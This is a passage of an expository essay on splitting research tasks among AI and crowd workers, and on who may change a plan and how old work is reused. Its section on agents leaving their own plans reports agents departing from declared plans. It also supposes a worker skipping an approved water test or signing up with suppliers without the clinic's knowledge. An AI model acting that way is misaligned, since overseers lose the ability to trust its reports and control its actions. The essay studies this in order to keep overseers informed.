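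This doesn't show that the agents valued their past effort. An agent that doesn't understand why a click failed may click again for that reason alone. The models that Cheng and colleagues told to stop at impossible tasks also often carried on, and they made that choice before they had done any work.

Researchers could test directly for a sunk-cost effect by giving two groups the same evidence, reusable results and remaining work, then telling one group that the plan had used three calls and the other that it had used 30. If the second group carried on more often, sunk costs would be the likely reason.

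The clinic can guard against the fallacy without waiting for such a test. Whoever writes the comparison can leave out the calls already made, so that they can't sway the worker who chooses. She needs to know only what each option still requires, how likely it is to succeed, and which results a new plan could use.

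## Who may change the plan

By the clinic's figures, a new split nets 55 calls and a patch nets 8. The worker who found the arsenic report may still be the wrong person to choose between them. She can see Q2 and a few notes, but nobody has told her what the clinic wants the filter for, how much money it has, or whether it would consider a different kind of equipment.

### Four rights

Changing a plan involves four rights, and one person need not hold them all:

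- *Reporting* a fault means telling someone that the plan may be wrong and passing on the evidence.
- *Proposing* a change means writing the new or reworded sub-questions.
- *Approving* a change makes the proposal the plan that everyone follows.
- *Granting budget* releases the calls that the new plan needs.

Every worker should be able to report a problem, because a false report wastes only the calls it takes to check. Proposing a change to the plan is also fairly safe, as long as nobody acts on it until it is approved. Approval is riskier, because a bad one can waste every remaining call.

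Approval and budget are separate, though easy to confuse. The clinic's new plan needs 25 calls, and the worker on Q2 has ten left. Even if she had the right to approve the plan, she wouldn't have enough calls to carry it out. Someone can also grant calls without approving a plan, for instance by giving her two more to check whether the test report is recent.

In Ought's scheme, whoever asks a sub-question sets its budget and has the right to increase it. Ought's program Patchwork has no separate way to report a fault. Feng and colleagues' system divides the rights more clearly, since workers can report problems and request changes, and the planner decides whether to make them.

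### Four possible deciders

The right to approve is the hardest one to place. The table compares four people who could hold it.

| Who decides | What she can see | How soon she can act | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worker who finds the fault | All the evidence, but little of the tree | At once | She mends her own branch and spoils another |
| The worker who made the split | The parent question and her own reasons | After one handover, if anyone can reach her | She has left, or she defends her split |
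| A separate planner | The sub-questions, the answers and the budget | When the reports reach her | The reports leave out what matters |
| The person who asked the main question | What the answer is for | After hours or days | She approves a plan she doesn't understand |

Letting the worker who finds a problem with the plan change it is fast, but two workers can make changes that each make sense in their own workspace and don't fit together. For example, the worker on Q2 might add a question about an arsenic unit for filter B while a worker on Q3 drops filter B because nobody nearby can repair it.

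The worker who split the task knows why she split it that way, which is useful. In Ought's scheme, though, she has usually left by the time an answer arrives. It is easy to call the same AI model again, but the new call has only the information in the notes. ReCAP succeeded less often without its earlier reasoning, which suggests that keeping the reasons for a split matters a good deal. Once the notes include those reasons, the original worker is needed less.

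A separate planner can compare branches, which the other two workers cannot. However, she depends on reports, and a warning can easily be left out before they reach her. She also may not know what the answer is for unless the person who asked the main question has told her.

That person is the slowest of the four and may know nothing about water treatment, but only she can say whether the answer to a different question would be useful to her.

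Whoever is responsible for a question can therefore approve changes to its sub-questions, as long as the question keeps its meaning. A change to the question itself needs approval from whoever asked it. For example, a worker on Q2 who can't find an independent test of filter B may look for the maker's test instead, without asking anyone. Adding a sub-question about a separate arsenic unit leaves "A or B?" intact, so a planner can approve that patch. The re-split replaces "A or B?" with "How can the clinic remove arsenic from its water?", so it needs the clinic's approval.

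### What to ask the clinic

The workers could easily be wrong about what the clinic would accept. It may already have ordered an arsenic unit. The filter may be for the laundry, or a donor may have offered money that covers only A or B. None of these facts would appear in a workspace unless somebody had thought to add them.

A message to the clinic could be short: "A test report shows arsenic in your water, and neither filter removes it. We suggest working out how to remove the arsenic instead of comparing A and B. This would take about 25 of the 36 remaining calls. Do you agree?" The test report should be attached.

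Suppose writing this message takes one call. If the workers go ahead without asking and the clinic has no use for the new question, they waste 25 calls. Asking therefore saves calls on average when the chance of a refusal is above 1 in 25, or 4%. Few workers could be 96% sure that a clinic they have never spoken to would accept the change.

The 25 calls needed fit within the clinic's limit of 60. Dropping the old plan frees 21, and the other four can come from unassigned calls. A planner who controls the top-level budget can release all 25 once the clinic has approved the question.

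Waiting for a reply may be a bigger drawback than the call itself. If the clinic takes a day to answer, the workers can use that time for work that is useful whatever it decides, such as finding out which tap the sample came from. The clinic can also avoid most delays by telling the planner at the start what she may decide herself. For example, it might let her change any sub-question and use up to ten unassigned calls, but require her to ask before she drops the choice between A and B. These instructions take little time to write, and without them the workers would have to guess what the clinic allows.

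### Turkomatic: letting the crowd write the plan

Kulkarni, Can and Hartmann (2012), in *Collaboratively Crowdsourcing Workflows with Turkomatic*, tested what happens when the people who receive a task also decide how to split it. Their program, Turkomatic, hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments. The requester, who pays for the work, described what she wanted in ordinary language. The program then applied a procedure called price-divide-solve:

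1. *Price:* A worker judges whether the task is simple enough to do for the payment on offer.
2. *Divide:* If it isn't, a worker splits it into smaller tasks, and each of these goes back to the first step.
3. *Solve:* If it is, a worker does it.

Workers then combine the solutions until they have an answer to the original request. The procedure is close to Ought's tree, except that it uses money where Ought's tree uses calls. It also resembles ADaPT, but Turkomatic relies on a worker's judgment before the task is attempted instead of waiting for a failure.

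Most of the unsupervised runs failed. In one, a request to plan a road trip grew to 55 subtasks, which at one call each would use up nearly all of the clinic's budget before anyone had combined the answers. Under the procedure, each worker judges whether her own piece is too big, but nobody checks whether the pieces still add up to a sensible trip.

Kulkarni and colleagues also had workers vote on the splits, but this did not help. The voters probably made the same mistakes, like two checkers with the same workspace.

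In other runs, the requester could watch the tree grow and intervene by editing tasks and solutions or asking the crowd for new ones. The program had rules for what to discard after an edit. A list of department chairs took three interventions, and an essay took four. Kulkarni and colleagues concluded that intervention improved the results substantially.

These were informal tests on a handful of tasks, so three and four are only a rough guide to how much supervision such work needs. They are still encouraging, because a requester who had to correct every split would save little by using a crowd, and these requesters corrected only a few. The requesters also knew what the result was for, and the voters did not.

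Some workers could not change the plan themselves, so they emailed the researchers to report faults in it. Since they were willing to go outside the program to do this, they would surely have used a button for reporting faults if the program had included one. The same button might be less useful with AI models, because they often carried on with impossible tasks.

### Crowd teams with a fixed plan

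Turkomatic's workers could split their own tasks, but in most crowd work the requester fixes the whole sequence beforehand. In *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough*, Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein (2018) studied 22 workers in six crowd teams that used fixed workflows for web development. The workflows helped workers coordinate but often stopped them from adapting the plan when it no longer fitted the work.

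According to 1cademy's *Workflows Prevent Workers from Pivoting*, a page of study notes on this research, workers couldn't carry out better alternatives even when they had identified them. According to the same notes, a workflow lets each person finish a step alone, which encourages her to think about that step rather than the final product. An isolated worker on Q2 has the same incentive to compare the two filters and stop there.

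1cademy's *Supporting Adaptation in Existing Crowdsourcing Platforms* lists several changes that the researchers suggested for existing platforms:

- a panic button with which a worker can signal that the design of the task needs to change
- a way for workers later in the sequence to inspect a task and return it to an earlier stage
- a project manager who monitors the workflow and deals with panic buttons and requests for revision
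- an explanation of the workflow and its default assumptions, so that workers know how their decisions affect others.

The first three correspond roughly to reporting, proposing and approving. Each falls short when the task was split wrongly. Pressing a button doesn't convey what the worker has found, so the button should also prompt them for the evidence. Returning a task to an earlier stage helps when somebody did it badly, but the clinic's plan is missing a question, so there is no earlier worker to return it to. The manager can fix this only if she has the right to add a question.

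The explanation of default assumptions may be the most useful of the four for the clinic. If every workspace had included the line "This plan assumes that either filter would make the water safe", the worker with the arsenic report would have seen at once that the report contradicted the plan. The line would have taken little of her 15 minutes.

Workers might also take over some of the manager's job. *Subcontracting Crowdwork* (2017) proposes that people on small-task platforms should be able to pass work to one another, which could include managing and improving tasks. It predicts better task design and fewer half-finished tasks. These are only predictions, though, and a worker needs to know what a task is for before she can improve it.

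The six teams show that skilled people who recognize a better plan may still be unable to adopt it, and improving their ability to notice faults won't solve that. But they all did one kind of work, and the sample is too small and narrow to show how common the problem is.

### Flash organizations

1cademy's *Supporting Open-Ended Adaptation in Future Crowdsourcing Platforms* records a more ambitious suggestion to treat the workflow as a scaffold that workers can edit as they go. Some of the same researchers had already built something like this. *Flash Organizations* (2017), by Valentine, Retelny and colleagues, describes groups of freelancers with roles, teams and a hierarchy, whose members could all propose changes to that structure. The researchers had first tried a fixed sequence of tasks, which kept failing because they couldn't fully split such open-ended goals in advance.

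They considered two simpler arrangements for changing the structure. If everyone can edit it directly, as in a wiki, people who disagree may keep undoing each other's changes. If only the leader can edit it, good ideas from below may never reach the plan. Their program, Foundry, borrows a method that programmers use to change shared code:

1. A member makes a copy of the whole organization and edits its tasks, roles or teams. The program highlights what she has changed.
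2. She brings in any changes that others have made to the original in the meantime.
3. She sends her proposal to the person one level above her. An alert appears in a channel that everybody can read, and anyone can discuss it there.
4. The reviewer accepts or rejects the proposal. If she accepts it, the program merges it into the original.
5. If two changes conflict, for example because one edits a task that the other has deleted, the program leaves the conflict to the reviewer.

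For small changes, such as more time for a task, a member can fill in a form instead.

Valentine and colleagues gave three leaders from outside the research team six weeks and a budget. One made an app that lets ambulance crews report injuries to a hospital, another a storytelling card game, and the third a website for planning client workshops. Together they hired 93 workers and spent about $89,000. All three finished on time, and expert reviewers found the products acceptable.

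In the ambulance app project, the people closest to the work found the plan's faults, and the leader, who knew what the app was for, decided what to do about them. Several developers reported that they could not do their work without a back-end, the part of the software that stores and delivers the data. Within an hour, the leader had hired three people to build one. Later, tests with users showed that the app also had to handle the most serious injuries. The leader sketched a new design, and the team leads turned it into proposals for 15 more tasks.

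The workshop leader faced a choice more like the clinic's. User feedback had changed the requirements, and he began to fear he would miss his deadline and overspend. All the teams then revised their plans to build a less ambitious product. A team lead could have worked out which features to cut to save the most time, but only the leader could say whether his company would accept a website without them.

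The three organizations made 566 changes through proposals. The table shows who proposed them, in percent.

| Organization | Changes | Leaders | Team leads | Other workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance app | 335 | 7.2 | 92.8 | 0.0 |
| Card game | 113 | 21.2 | 47.8 | 31.0 |
| Workshop website | 118 | 66.9 | 17.9 | 15.3 |

The rows add up to 22.4% for leaders, 68.2% for team leads and 9.4% for other workers. In their text, Valentine and colleagues seem to have swapped the figures for leaders and other workers. The zero for the ambulance app is also puzzling, because they describe a marketer on that project who proposed four changes to its website. Perhaps they counted him as a team lead. Whichever percentages are correct, everyone had the right to propose changes, and team leads used it most.

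This arrangement worked for people who could see the timeline and the whole organization's structure. A worker in Ought's scheme sees only her own workspace, so her proposals would probably be worse. Valentine and colleagues say that earlier crowd systems, including Turkomatic, had trouble when workers wrote their own plans because the workers lacked context. The study also has no comparison group, so it shows that a crowd organization can revise its plan about four times a day and still finish, but not that it does better than one under other rules.

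Some workers complained that because leaders could change the plan freely, they planned less carefully and changed it too often. Others saw little point in recording small changes such as bug fixes, so they made them without updating the plan in Foundry. This saved time, but the plan no longer described everything people were doing.

### Lead agents and their helpers

Designers of AI systems have begun to borrow from this research. *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2023) reviews 107 papers, and its strategies for more creative results include letting the user guide the work and using adaptable structures. But many recent systems leave the plan to one model, a lead agent that splits the task and sends the parts to helpers.

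In these systems, which include AOrchestra and HTN-Orchestrate, helpers report to the lead, which decides whether to change the plan. Even in Feng and colleagues' system, where helpers can request a particular change, the lead can refuse it.

Having a single decision-maker avoids conflicting changes to the plan, and a lead agent can read a report within seconds. The user's role is less clear. If the lead may change the main question as well as the sub-questions, it might solve the clinic's problem quickly, or it might replace it with a problem the clinic doesn't have. Under the rule about who approves a change, a lead agent can rewrite its own division of the task but should go back to the user before it rewrites her question.

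It is also unclear how much an agent gains from the right to re-plan. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, a study from September 2026, compared four designs:

- *Predefined:* The agent writes a plan and follows it to the end, and nobody can revise it.
- *Sequential:* The agent takes one step, looks at the result and revises the rest of the plan if necessary.
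- *Hierarchical:* A lead agent splits the task into subgoals, gives them to helpers and combines their work.
- *Search:* The agent writes several plans and carries out each one, and a model acting as judge picks the best attempt.

They tested these designs with three models on household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-only simulated home, on two sets of web tasks (Mind2Web and WebArena), and on SWE-bench Verified, where the agent has to fix faults in real software. The sequential design beat the predefined one in 7 of the 12 combinations of model and task set, including all three in the simulated home. On the software tasks, however, Gemma-4-26B solved 24.7% with a plan it couldn't change and 17.0% when it could revise the plan after each step.

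The design with a lead agent and helpers beat the sequential design in 9 of the 12 combinations. Re-planning can't explain this advantage, because Oota and colleagues describe only the sequential design as revising its plan. The designs also differ in how they carry out a plan, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of revising it. Still, the software result counts somewhat against the assumption that more re-planning always helps.

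### Agents that leave their own plans

An agent can also depart from its written plan without using any right to change it. To measure how often this happens, Oota and colleagues had each model write a plan, then gave that plan to an ordinary ReAct agent, which chooses one action at a time. The agent could read the plan but was not forced to follow it. A program then checked whether the agent had carried out, in the planned order, every step that the program could match to an action. Extra actions between steps did not count against the agent.

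Most agents failed this check most of the time. Depending on the model, they kept to the plan in 21.5 to 27.4% of runs in the simulated home, 28.2 to 44.6% on Mind2Web, 42.2 to 67.9% on WebArena, and 12.1 to 25.4% on the software tasks. Oota and colleagues summarize the results outside WebArena as 22 to 45%, which leaves out the lowest figure in their table, Gemma's 12.1%.

Longer plans came through whole less often. The table shows the percentage of Mind2Web runs that kept to the plan.

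| Steps in the plan | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 | 39.2 | 31.5 | 24.8 |
| 6–7 | 31.2 | 17.9 | 13.4 |
| 8–10 | 10.0 | 8.6 | 12.7 |
| More than 10 | 5.9 | 4.2 | 11.3 |

Much of this drop may come from the check itself, because a single missing step fails it and longer plans have more steps to miss. If an agent kept each step with a probability of 80%, independently of the others, it would complete a five-step plan in order 33% of the time and a ten-step plan 11% of the time. An agent could therefore be equally faithful at every step and still produce a table much like this one. In the simulated home, however, the drop was too steep for that explanation. Gemma kept to 49.6% of its plans with four or five steps but only 4.8% of those with six or seven.

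The check is also unreliable. Two people judged 100 of the runs in the simulated home, and their agreement with each other was 0.35 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. The program agreed with them about as well, at 0.31 and 0.34. So the exact percentages are not very reliable, and people evidently find it hard to judge whether an agent followed its plan. The three models are also not among the strongest of 2026, and better ones may follow their plans more closely.

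Even so, the study shows why a good result is poor evidence that an agent followed its plan. DeepSeek's model completed 48.0% of the household tasks in this setup but kept to its plan in only 27.4% of runs. If both figures cover the same runs, the model succeeded without following its plan in at least 20.6% of them. For Qwen's model, the same subtraction gives at least 30.3%.

Making agents follow their plans seemed to help. When a program enforced the plan's structure, DeepSeek's model completed 84.0% of the household tasks with the hierarchical design and 91.8% with the search design. The second figure is partly due to the search design trying several plans. But when the program enforced a single predefined plan, the model completed only 55.6%. Following a plan strictly therefore helps less than these gains suggest. For the clinic, it would mean finishing the comparison of A and B.

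### Why the person who approved a plan needs to see departures

Some departures from a plan are improvements. An agent that finds a cupboard empty should look elsewhere, even if that isn't in its plan. But departing from the plan becomes a problem when somebody has approved it and believes the agent is still following it.

Suppose the clinic approves the new question and a plan that includes a second water test, because the amount of arsenic determines which equipment will work. A worker reads in a brochure that a certain unit "removes arsenic", decides the test is unnecessary and skips it. The recommendation the clinic receives looks the same as it would have after a test. The clinic believes the workers chose the unit to suit its water, and may install one that is too weak. If it had known the test was skipped, it could have ordered one before buying anything.

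Approval covers what the workers may do as well as what they should find out. The clinic agreed to some reading and a water test. If an agent also contacts suppliers and signs up for a trial, it has done something the clinic never considered. The check that Oota and colleagues used would pass such a run because it ignores extra actions. That is reasonable for measuring whether an agent completed its plan, but the extra action may be what matters most to an overseer.

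The clinic also can't protect itself just by reading the plan more carefully at the start. Oota and colleagues had a model grade plans for the household tasks from 0 to 3. The plans DeepSeek's model wrote for the unenforced setup scored 2.84 and succeeded 48% of the time, while its plans for the search design scored only 2.53 but succeeded 91% of the time. Across individual tasks, the grade had almost no relation to success, with correlations no stronger than 0.18. An expert might grade plans better than this model did, but how well a plan reads is weak evidence of whether it will work.

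But the clinic should not have to approve every change to the plan. If one step in five changes, a plan of 25 calls produces about five requests, and waiting a day for each reply would delay the work by a week. The clinic would probably start approving requests unread. Workers can make most changes first and report them afterwards, in one line that gives the step they changed and the finding that prompted the change. They should ask beforehand if a change would alter the main question, exceed the budget, drop a safety check or do something irreversible. For example, they would need the clinic's approval to skip the water test but not to read a different brochure.

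## Rebuilding the tree and keeping the work that still holds

Suppose the clinic agrees to replace "A or B?" with "How can the clinic remove arsenic from its water?" The workers have already made 17 calls under the old question, and some of their findings may still be useful. To use those findings, they need a way to change the tree, because in Ought's basic scheme a workspace closes as soon as its worker replies.

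### Editing workspaces that stay open

The program can simply keep every workspace open, which Ought calls *persistence*. A tree can then start with the answer "I don't know" and get better in small steps. At each step, the program shows a worker one workspace, and she either makes a small improvement or passes. Changes spread as follows:

1. If she changes a reply, the program sends the new reply to the parent workspace and marks that workspace as *stale*, meaning that it rests on something that has changed.
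2. If she rewords a sub-question, the program sends the new wording down and marks the sub-question's workspace as stale.
3. Another worker looks at the stale workspace. If she changes its reply or its sub-questions, the marks move one level further. If she changes nothing, they stop there.

Every stale workspace takes at least one call, even if the worker reads it and changes nothing. In the tree of 121 questions used earlier, a new answer at the bottom can affect only the four workspaces above it. Rewording one of the three questions just below the top can affect that question and the 39 below it, and checking all of them takes at least 40 calls.

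Ought leaves the choice of which workspace comes next to an algorithm, because each worker sees only one. Looping over all the workspaces might be good enough if only the final quality matters, but a clinic with 36 calls doesn't have enough calls for that. Ought's best guess is that a sub-question should start with a small share of its parent's calls and receive more later. Raising its budget would also mark the workspace as stale, so that someone decides what to do with the extra calls.

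Editing also makes the tree harder to understand. If Q2 is reworded after a worker answers it, anyone who reads her answer under the new wording may misunderstand it. Ought points out that each worker sees only one version of an edited workspace, whereas one person doing all the work would remember the earlier versions. The clinic can later find out why the plan changed only if the program saved those versions.

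### Asking a new question about the old work

Ought's program Patchwork never edits anything. In its notes on the program, Ought suggests that a worker who regrets a question should ask a better one and attach pointers to the old question and the work it led to. The clinic's workers could ask, "How can the clinic remove arsenic from its water, given that we previously asked #1, which led to the work in #2?"

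The old tree then stays complete, with every answer next to the question it was written for. However, the program doesn't mark anything as worth keeping, so whoever works on the new question has to search #2, and each search takes at least one call. If she doesn't think to look for transport costs, another worker will find them again.

Ought admits that re-asking is probably less convenient than editing, and would reconsider edits if re-asking can't imitate them well. It says the two most important cases are asking the same question with a larger budget and asking it about a slightly different object. The second case will arise when the clinic wants an arsenic unit's five-year cost instead of a filter's.

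Editing is better for a patch. If the clinic had only added a sub-question about a separate arsenic unit, the rest of the tree could have stayed as it was. Re-asking is better for a re-split because nearly all of the old workspaces are about A or B. Editing the main question would make those workspaces stale, and the clinic would have to look at each one to learn very little.

### Turkomatic's rules for discarding work

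With either method, someone has to decide which old answers to trust. Turkomatic, the crowdsourcing program whose requesters could edit the tree while workers were filling it in, decided by position. After an edit, it discarded

- everything below the edited task
- solutions further up that had used the task's result
- later tasks in the same sequence.

The last rule exists because work on a later step may have been built on an earlier one. In a road trip plan, for example, the hotel for the third night depends on where the second day ends. The rules are easy to apply because the program needs only the shape of the tree and the order of the tasks.

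If the clinic edited only Q2, these rules would discard the five calls made there and keep the 12 in Q1, which came earlier. But the clinic is changing the main question, and Q1 and Q2 are both below it in the tree, so the rules would discard all 17 calls, including the test report that prompted the edit.

### Recording what each answer used

The test report describes the clinic's water, so its truth doesn't depend on filters A and B. A program can recognize this if it records what each answer depends on. Doyle built such a program in 1979, known as a reason maintenance or *truth maintenance* system, which uses these records to trace the consequences of a change.

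A small puzzle in *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) shows how much work such records can save. Three unknowns, *x*, *y* and *z*, can each be 0 or 1. A program computes *a* from *x*, *b* from *y* and *c* from *z*, and each step takes a lot of computation. The program has to find every combination in which *a* differs from *b* and *b* differs from *c*.

- Trying all eight combinations separately takes 24 expensive computations.
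- Making the choices in order, and returning to the latest one with an untried value after each combination, takes 14.
- Keeping every result, along with a record of what it depends on, takes six, one for each value of each unknown.

The method with 14 computations is wasteful because returning to a choice erases everything that came after it. When *x* changes from 0 to 1, the program loses *b* and *c*, although neither depends on *x*. Turkomatic's rule about later tasks has the same weakness, because it treats every later task as if it depended on the earlier one.

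Older truth maintenance systems marked each statement as currently believed or not believed. De Kleer's system labels each statement with the sets of assumptions under which it holds. The program keeps a statement if the current assumptions include every assumption in at least one of its sets. For example, "Five years of cartridges for filter A cost this much" has the label {the clinic buys A}. The new plan doesn't include that assumption, so the program sets the statement aside without examining it. If the clinic returned to filter A, the statement would hold again and nobody would have to recompute it.

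The system also records sets of assumptions that contradict one another. The clinic could record that "the test report is right" and "filter A alone makes the water safe" can't both be true. A worker in the new plan who proposes filter A alone as a cheap solution would then see at once that the test report rules it out.

Failures are harder to carry over than results. De Kleer notes that a rule that led nowhere under the old assumptions may work under the new ones, so a program that skips it may miss a solution. Most programs tried such rules again, even though this may repeat work. The clinic should likewise retry questions that got a "cannot answer" reply. A worker's failure to find an independent test of filter B is no reason to expect the same for an arsenic unit from another maker.

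A computer can automatically record what each of its steps used, but a worker has to spend part of her 15 minutes writing it down. She can fairly reliably list the documents and answers she read, but she is more likely to leave out an assumption she didn't notice she was making.

### What survives of the clinic's work

With such records, the clinic can judge each piece of old work separately. As before, all the figures are invented.

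| Work already done | Calls | What it rests on | Keep? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1: prices of A, B and their cartridges | 7 | The clinic buys A or B | No |
| Q1: transport and labour costs | 5 | Local prices and the road to the clinic | Yes |
| Q2: comparing how A and B clean the water | 4 | The clinic buys A or B | No |
| Q2: finding the test report | 1 | The sample came from the clinic's water | Yes |

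The new question has four sub-questions. The table shows how many calls the workers plan for it with and without the old results.

| Step | Reusing nothing | Reusing old results |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting the question | 2 | 2 |
| How much arsenic is in the water? | 6 | 6 |
| Which equipment would remove that much? | 9 | 9 |
| What would it cost over five years? | 8 | 3 |
| Who could install and repair it? | 4 | 4 |
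| Combining the answers | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 30 | 25 |

The whole saving comes from the transport and labour costs. The test report is worth far more to the clinic, but it doesn't lower the total, because even the plan that reuses nothing assumes the workers know about the arsenic.

### Redoing only what has changed

The new plan may also need changes. If the second water test finds more arsenic than the old report did, the workers will have to choose the equipment again and perhaps redo the cost and the repairs.

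Programs can handle such updates with *self-adjusting computation*, which Ought says persistent workspaces might recreate. *Efficient Parallel Self-Adjusting Computation* (Anderson, Blelloch and colleagues, 2021) describes how the program runs once and records which data each step reads. When some of the data changes, the program reruns the steps that read it, then the steps that read their results, and so on.

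For example, to add 1,024 numbers, a program can split the list in half, add up each half in the same way and then add the two totals. That takes 1,023 additions. If one number changes later, the program redoes only the ten additions that depend on it and keeps the other 1,013 results.

Anderson and colleagues' version marks every step that read changed data and everything above it in the tree. It then works down from the top, skipping unmarked branches. It can update independent branches at the same time, but when one step has to follow another, it reruns them in that order. The records alone wouldn't guarantee a safe order, because a rerun step may do something new that a later step then depends on for the first time. In the clinic's case, a worker who recalculated the cost before the equipment choice was redone might price a unit that somebody else was about to reject.

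They also prove a bound on the work that an update takes:

O(*W* + *R* × *h*)

Here *W* is the work done in only one of the two runs, old or new, *R* is the number of affected readings, and *h* is the height of the tree. O(…) means that the work grows no faster than the expression in parentheses, apart from a constant factor. A small change in the data is therefore quick to process only if it changes little of the work. In some procedures, one changed input affects nearly everything, as the clinic's arsenic report did.

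*An experimental analysis of self-adjusting computation* reports that rerunning only the affected steps rarely saves much time. For many programs and changes, it is no faster than starting again. The article therefore combines this approach with *memoization*, which means storing results to look up later. The combined method uses records of what each step read to find the work to redo, and stored results to find the work it can keep.

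After a re-split, the clinic depends mostly on the stored results. Its old cost question is not in the new tree, so marks would never connect it to the new cost question. But the new question also needs the prices of transport and labour, which a worker will find by searching the old answers.

Anderson and colleagues require every step to produce exactly the same output when it runs again on the same input, which is hard for people and language models to do. A worker who redoes an answer may word it differently or make a different mistake, and the program may treat the difference as a change and mark more of the tree.

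### Stopping early when an answer comes out the same

If a redone answer is the same as before, nothing that depends on it needs redoing. Programmers call this *early cutoff*. Mokhov, Mitchell and Peyton Jones (2020) count it among the features that distinguish one build system from another. Build systems are programs that rebuild software after part of it changes.

The comparison can also be limited to the parts of an answer that later work uses. In a blog post, ezyang (2016) describes how GHC, a Haskell compiler, handles a file that uses only some pieces of another file. If the other file changes but those pieces don't, GHC stops and reports that there is nothing to do. Similarly, if a worker corrects the plumber's address in an answer about labour costs, nobody has to redo the total.

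Stopping when a redone answer comes out unchanged can save a lot of work in a deep tree. Suppose someone redoes an answer at the bottom of the 121-question tree, and each redone answer has a 50% chance of coming out unchanged. Stopping early reduces the average number of answers redone above it from four to 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625 ≈ 0.94.

A program can check whether two numbers are equal more easily than whether two paragraphs mean the same thing. Asking a worker to compare the paragraphs takes one call, so the comparison isn't worth making if only one answer above them is left to redo and redoing it also takes one call.

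The early stop could also have hidden the arsenic. Suppose one worker had already answered Q2 with "Filter A removes more sediment and bacteria than filter B", and a second worker then found the test report but gave Q2 the same answer, word for word. A program that compared only the answers would stop there, and the test report would never reach the top of the tree. The program should therefore also compare any warnings or findings attached to the answers.

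### Caching, and why a visible budget spoils it

Patchwork stores actions as well as answers. It records what a worker did with each workspace in a *cache*, and when an identical workspace comes up again, it repeats the recorded action instead of making a call.

Locked pointers make a cache much more useful. Suppose a worker sees "What does it cost to deliver #1?" and asks "How heavy is #1?" without unlocking the pointer. Her choice can't have depended on what #1 stands for, so the program can reuse it whether #1 is a filter, an arsenic unit or anything else. The clinic would get her way of splitting the question without another call, but would still need to find the new item's weight.

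Showing a budget in the workspace makes it harder to reuse earlier answers. If the delivery question has a budget of 12 calls in the old plan and 15 in the new one, the two workspaces differ, so the program sends the question to a worker again. Ought expects visible budgets to reduce the number of matches substantially. It suggests rounding them to the nearest power of ten, so that 12 and 15 both appear as 10, or hiding them behind a pointer that workers can ask about. The program could also learn to predict when two workspaces are similar enough to treat alike, although it would sometimes be wrong.

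Reusing a cached answer repeats any mistake in it. Asking three workers and taking the majority answer helps only if they make mistakes independently. If the program takes the second and third answers from the cache, all three agree and the majority is no more reliable than one worker. The program should therefore turn the cache off whenever somebody wants a second opinion. It should also record the date of each answer, since a price from last year may be wrong even if the question hasn't changed.

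### Answers that carry old assumptions

Suppose the old work on transport contains the answer "Delivery costs 90." The workers who found it were thinking of a water filter and may have asked a motorbike courier, but an arsenic unit could be too heavy for a motorbike. The answer would still be true for the filter, and its label might list only the assumption that the price list is current, because nobody thought of the parcel's size as an assumption. Reusing the answer in the new plan would then make the arsenic unit look cheaper than it is.

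The clinic can test an old answer in three steps:

1. A worker reads the answer with its original question and notes, and rewrites it as a statement that someone could check without knowing the old plan.
2. Another worker, who sees the statement and the new question but not the old plan, lists what would have to be true for the new plan to use it.
3. If the statement meets those conditions, the clinic keeps it. If it doesn't, or if finding out would take more calls than redoing the answer, the clinic redoes it.

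In this example, the notes show that the price is for a truck, so the statement becomes "Hiring a truck to bring up to half a tonne to the clinic costs 90 per trip." This answer passes because the new plan needs a price for delivering something heavier than a filter but much lighter than half a tonne. "Fitting the equipment takes two hours of a plumber's time" would fail because it describes filters A and B, though the plumber's hourly rate would pass.

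If testing both the transport and labour costs takes two calls and keeping them saves five, testing is worthwhile when they have more than a 40% chance of passing. At 80%, the average gain is 5 × 0.8 − 2 = 2 calls. That difference would hardly matter to the clinic, which could reasonably redo the work to avoid the risk. In a much larger tree, where the results of hundreds of calls might still hold, testing could save many more calls.

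Workers can make the test easier by writing answers with reuse in mind. A price per trip with a weight limit will fit many more plans than a five-year total for filter A, which fits only one.

### Replacing part of a plan while keeping its links

Results are one thing to save, and the plan itself is another. He, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, a study presented in May 2026, tested what happens when a language model rewrites only part of a plan. In their program, AMBIPOM, a plan is a diagram of steps for specialized AI agents, and a link between two steps means that one uses the other's output. A user selects some steps and describes the change she wants. The model then rewrites those steps but has to keep their links to the rest:

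new plan = rewritten part ⊕ rest of the old plan

The symbol ⊕ means fitting the two back together. The revision fails if the rewritten steps no longer accept the same inputs or produce the same outputs.

He and colleagues built 1,150 faulty plans by damaging 200 sound ones, and wrote an instruction for repairing each. They compared four methods: rewriting the whole plan, rewriting a part without seeing the rest, rewriting a part while seeing the rest, and listing edits for the program to carry out. The planner was GPT-4o, an old model by 2026. They also carried out the repaired plans for mathematical problems, and the table shows the percentage that gave the right answer.

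| Repair needed | Whole plan | Part, rest hidden | Part, rest visible | List of edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a missing step | 86.0 | 12.8 | 37.8 | 26.8 |
| Reword a step | 86.0 | 90.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
| Give a step to another agent | 86.0 | 80.0 | 72.0 | 86.0 |
| Merge steps in a sequence | 86.0 | 85.7 | 90.0 | 37.0 |
| Merge parallel steps | 76.0 | 2.0 | 40.0 | 16.7 |
| Average | 84.0 | 54.5 | 65.7 | 55.3 |

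The percentages leave out revisions that failed before anyone could carry out the plan. This inflates the average for the list of edits, where 53 of 250 revisions failed this way. Counting these failures as wrong answers would lower that average from 55% to about 44%.

Rewriting only part of the plan necessarily left the other steps unchanged. Rewriting the whole plan also left at least 97% of them unchanged on average for every type of repair, so the partial method had little damage to prevent. The instructions in this benchmark described the exact repair, and the model might have changed more if the request had been vaguer.

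Keeping the links fixed seems to have been right. When the researchers let the model change them, its average fell from 54.5% to 18.7% with the rest of the plan hidden, and from 65.7% to 50.6% with it visible. Fixed links also don't explain the poor result for adding a step. With the rest of the plan hidden, letting the model change the links raised that result only from 12.8% to 13.0%, while showing the model the rest of the plan raised it to 37.8%. A model probably has trouble working out what a missing step should do when it can't see the others.

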